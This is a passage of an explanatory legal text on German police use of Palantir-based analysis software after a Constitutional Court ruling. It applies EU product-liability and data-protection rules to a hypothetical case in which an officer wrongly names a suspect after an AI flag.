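Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. In each case, they also had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data were suitable. Individual officers therefore had to record the reasons for an analysis as well as its steps.

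The ruling concerned using data from many sources to prevent crimes. Martin is investigating crimes already committed and has a warrant for a single phone, so the ruling does not decide his case. It would be more relevant if the force added Sarah's and Jonas's messages to a shared platform and searched them in other investigations.

### The disputes over Palantir since the ruling

The judgment restricted such software but did not ban it, and German states have continued to adopt it. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would create a legal basis for the state's planned system, VeRA, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. Hesse narrowed its law later that year and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria passed its law in 2024 and began using VeRA, which also runs on Palantir software. North Rhine-Westphalia uses another version of that software, and Baden-Württemberg's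 parliament voted in November 2025 to allow its police to use it.

The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which had brought the Hesse complaint with other groups, also challenged the laws in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2022 and in Bavaria in July 2025. One of its objections is that the analysis can include victims and witnesses. The Constitutional Court had not decided these two complaints by the end of 2025. Critics also dislike making German police dependent on an American supplier. A different supplier would remove that concern, but not GFF's objection to how much data the police may combine and for what reason.

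### Who pays for a mistake

Constitutional law limits what the police may do, but Jonas will also want to know who has to compensate him. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software developers. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

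A developer can be liable even after the sale for a defect that arises from an update under its control, and a court may take into account a product's ability to keep learning. AI-Tech Corp could therefore be liable if its unannounced update made the software defective. An officer's mistake that contributed to the damage would not by itself reduce what the firm owed an injured person, although the firm might recover some of the money from the force under national law.

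Even so, the directive would probably not help Jonas. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. Humiliation, loss of privacy and a false suspicion are not enough by themselves. If the search left him with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, he would still have to show that a defect in the software caused it, and the firm would argue that the real cause was Martin's decision to name him.

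Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Each country's own rules on fault and proof still govern such claims.

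Jonas would have gained little from that proposal either. It was not meant to cover harm caused by a human assessment when an AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a human act, as with any other mistake. That is true of Martin's decision to name Jonas, but less true of the flag that drew Martin's attention to the message, because the flag depended on a firm's update as well as on his threshold.

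Jonas's best claim is therefore against the authorities. The Law Enforcement Directive entitles people to compensation for damage caused by unlawful processing of their data, including non-financial damage. Jonas would still have to show that the processing was unlawful, and a reasonable search can turn out to be mistaken without being unlawful.

In Germany, the state also normally pays when an official breaches a duty owed to someone, and can recover the money from the official only if he acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If Martin was merely careless in not checking whether Jonas collected stamps, he would not have to repay the state, though his superiors could still discipline him. If the state accused him of gross negligence, the provenance record could help him by showing how many other messages he had to read that day.
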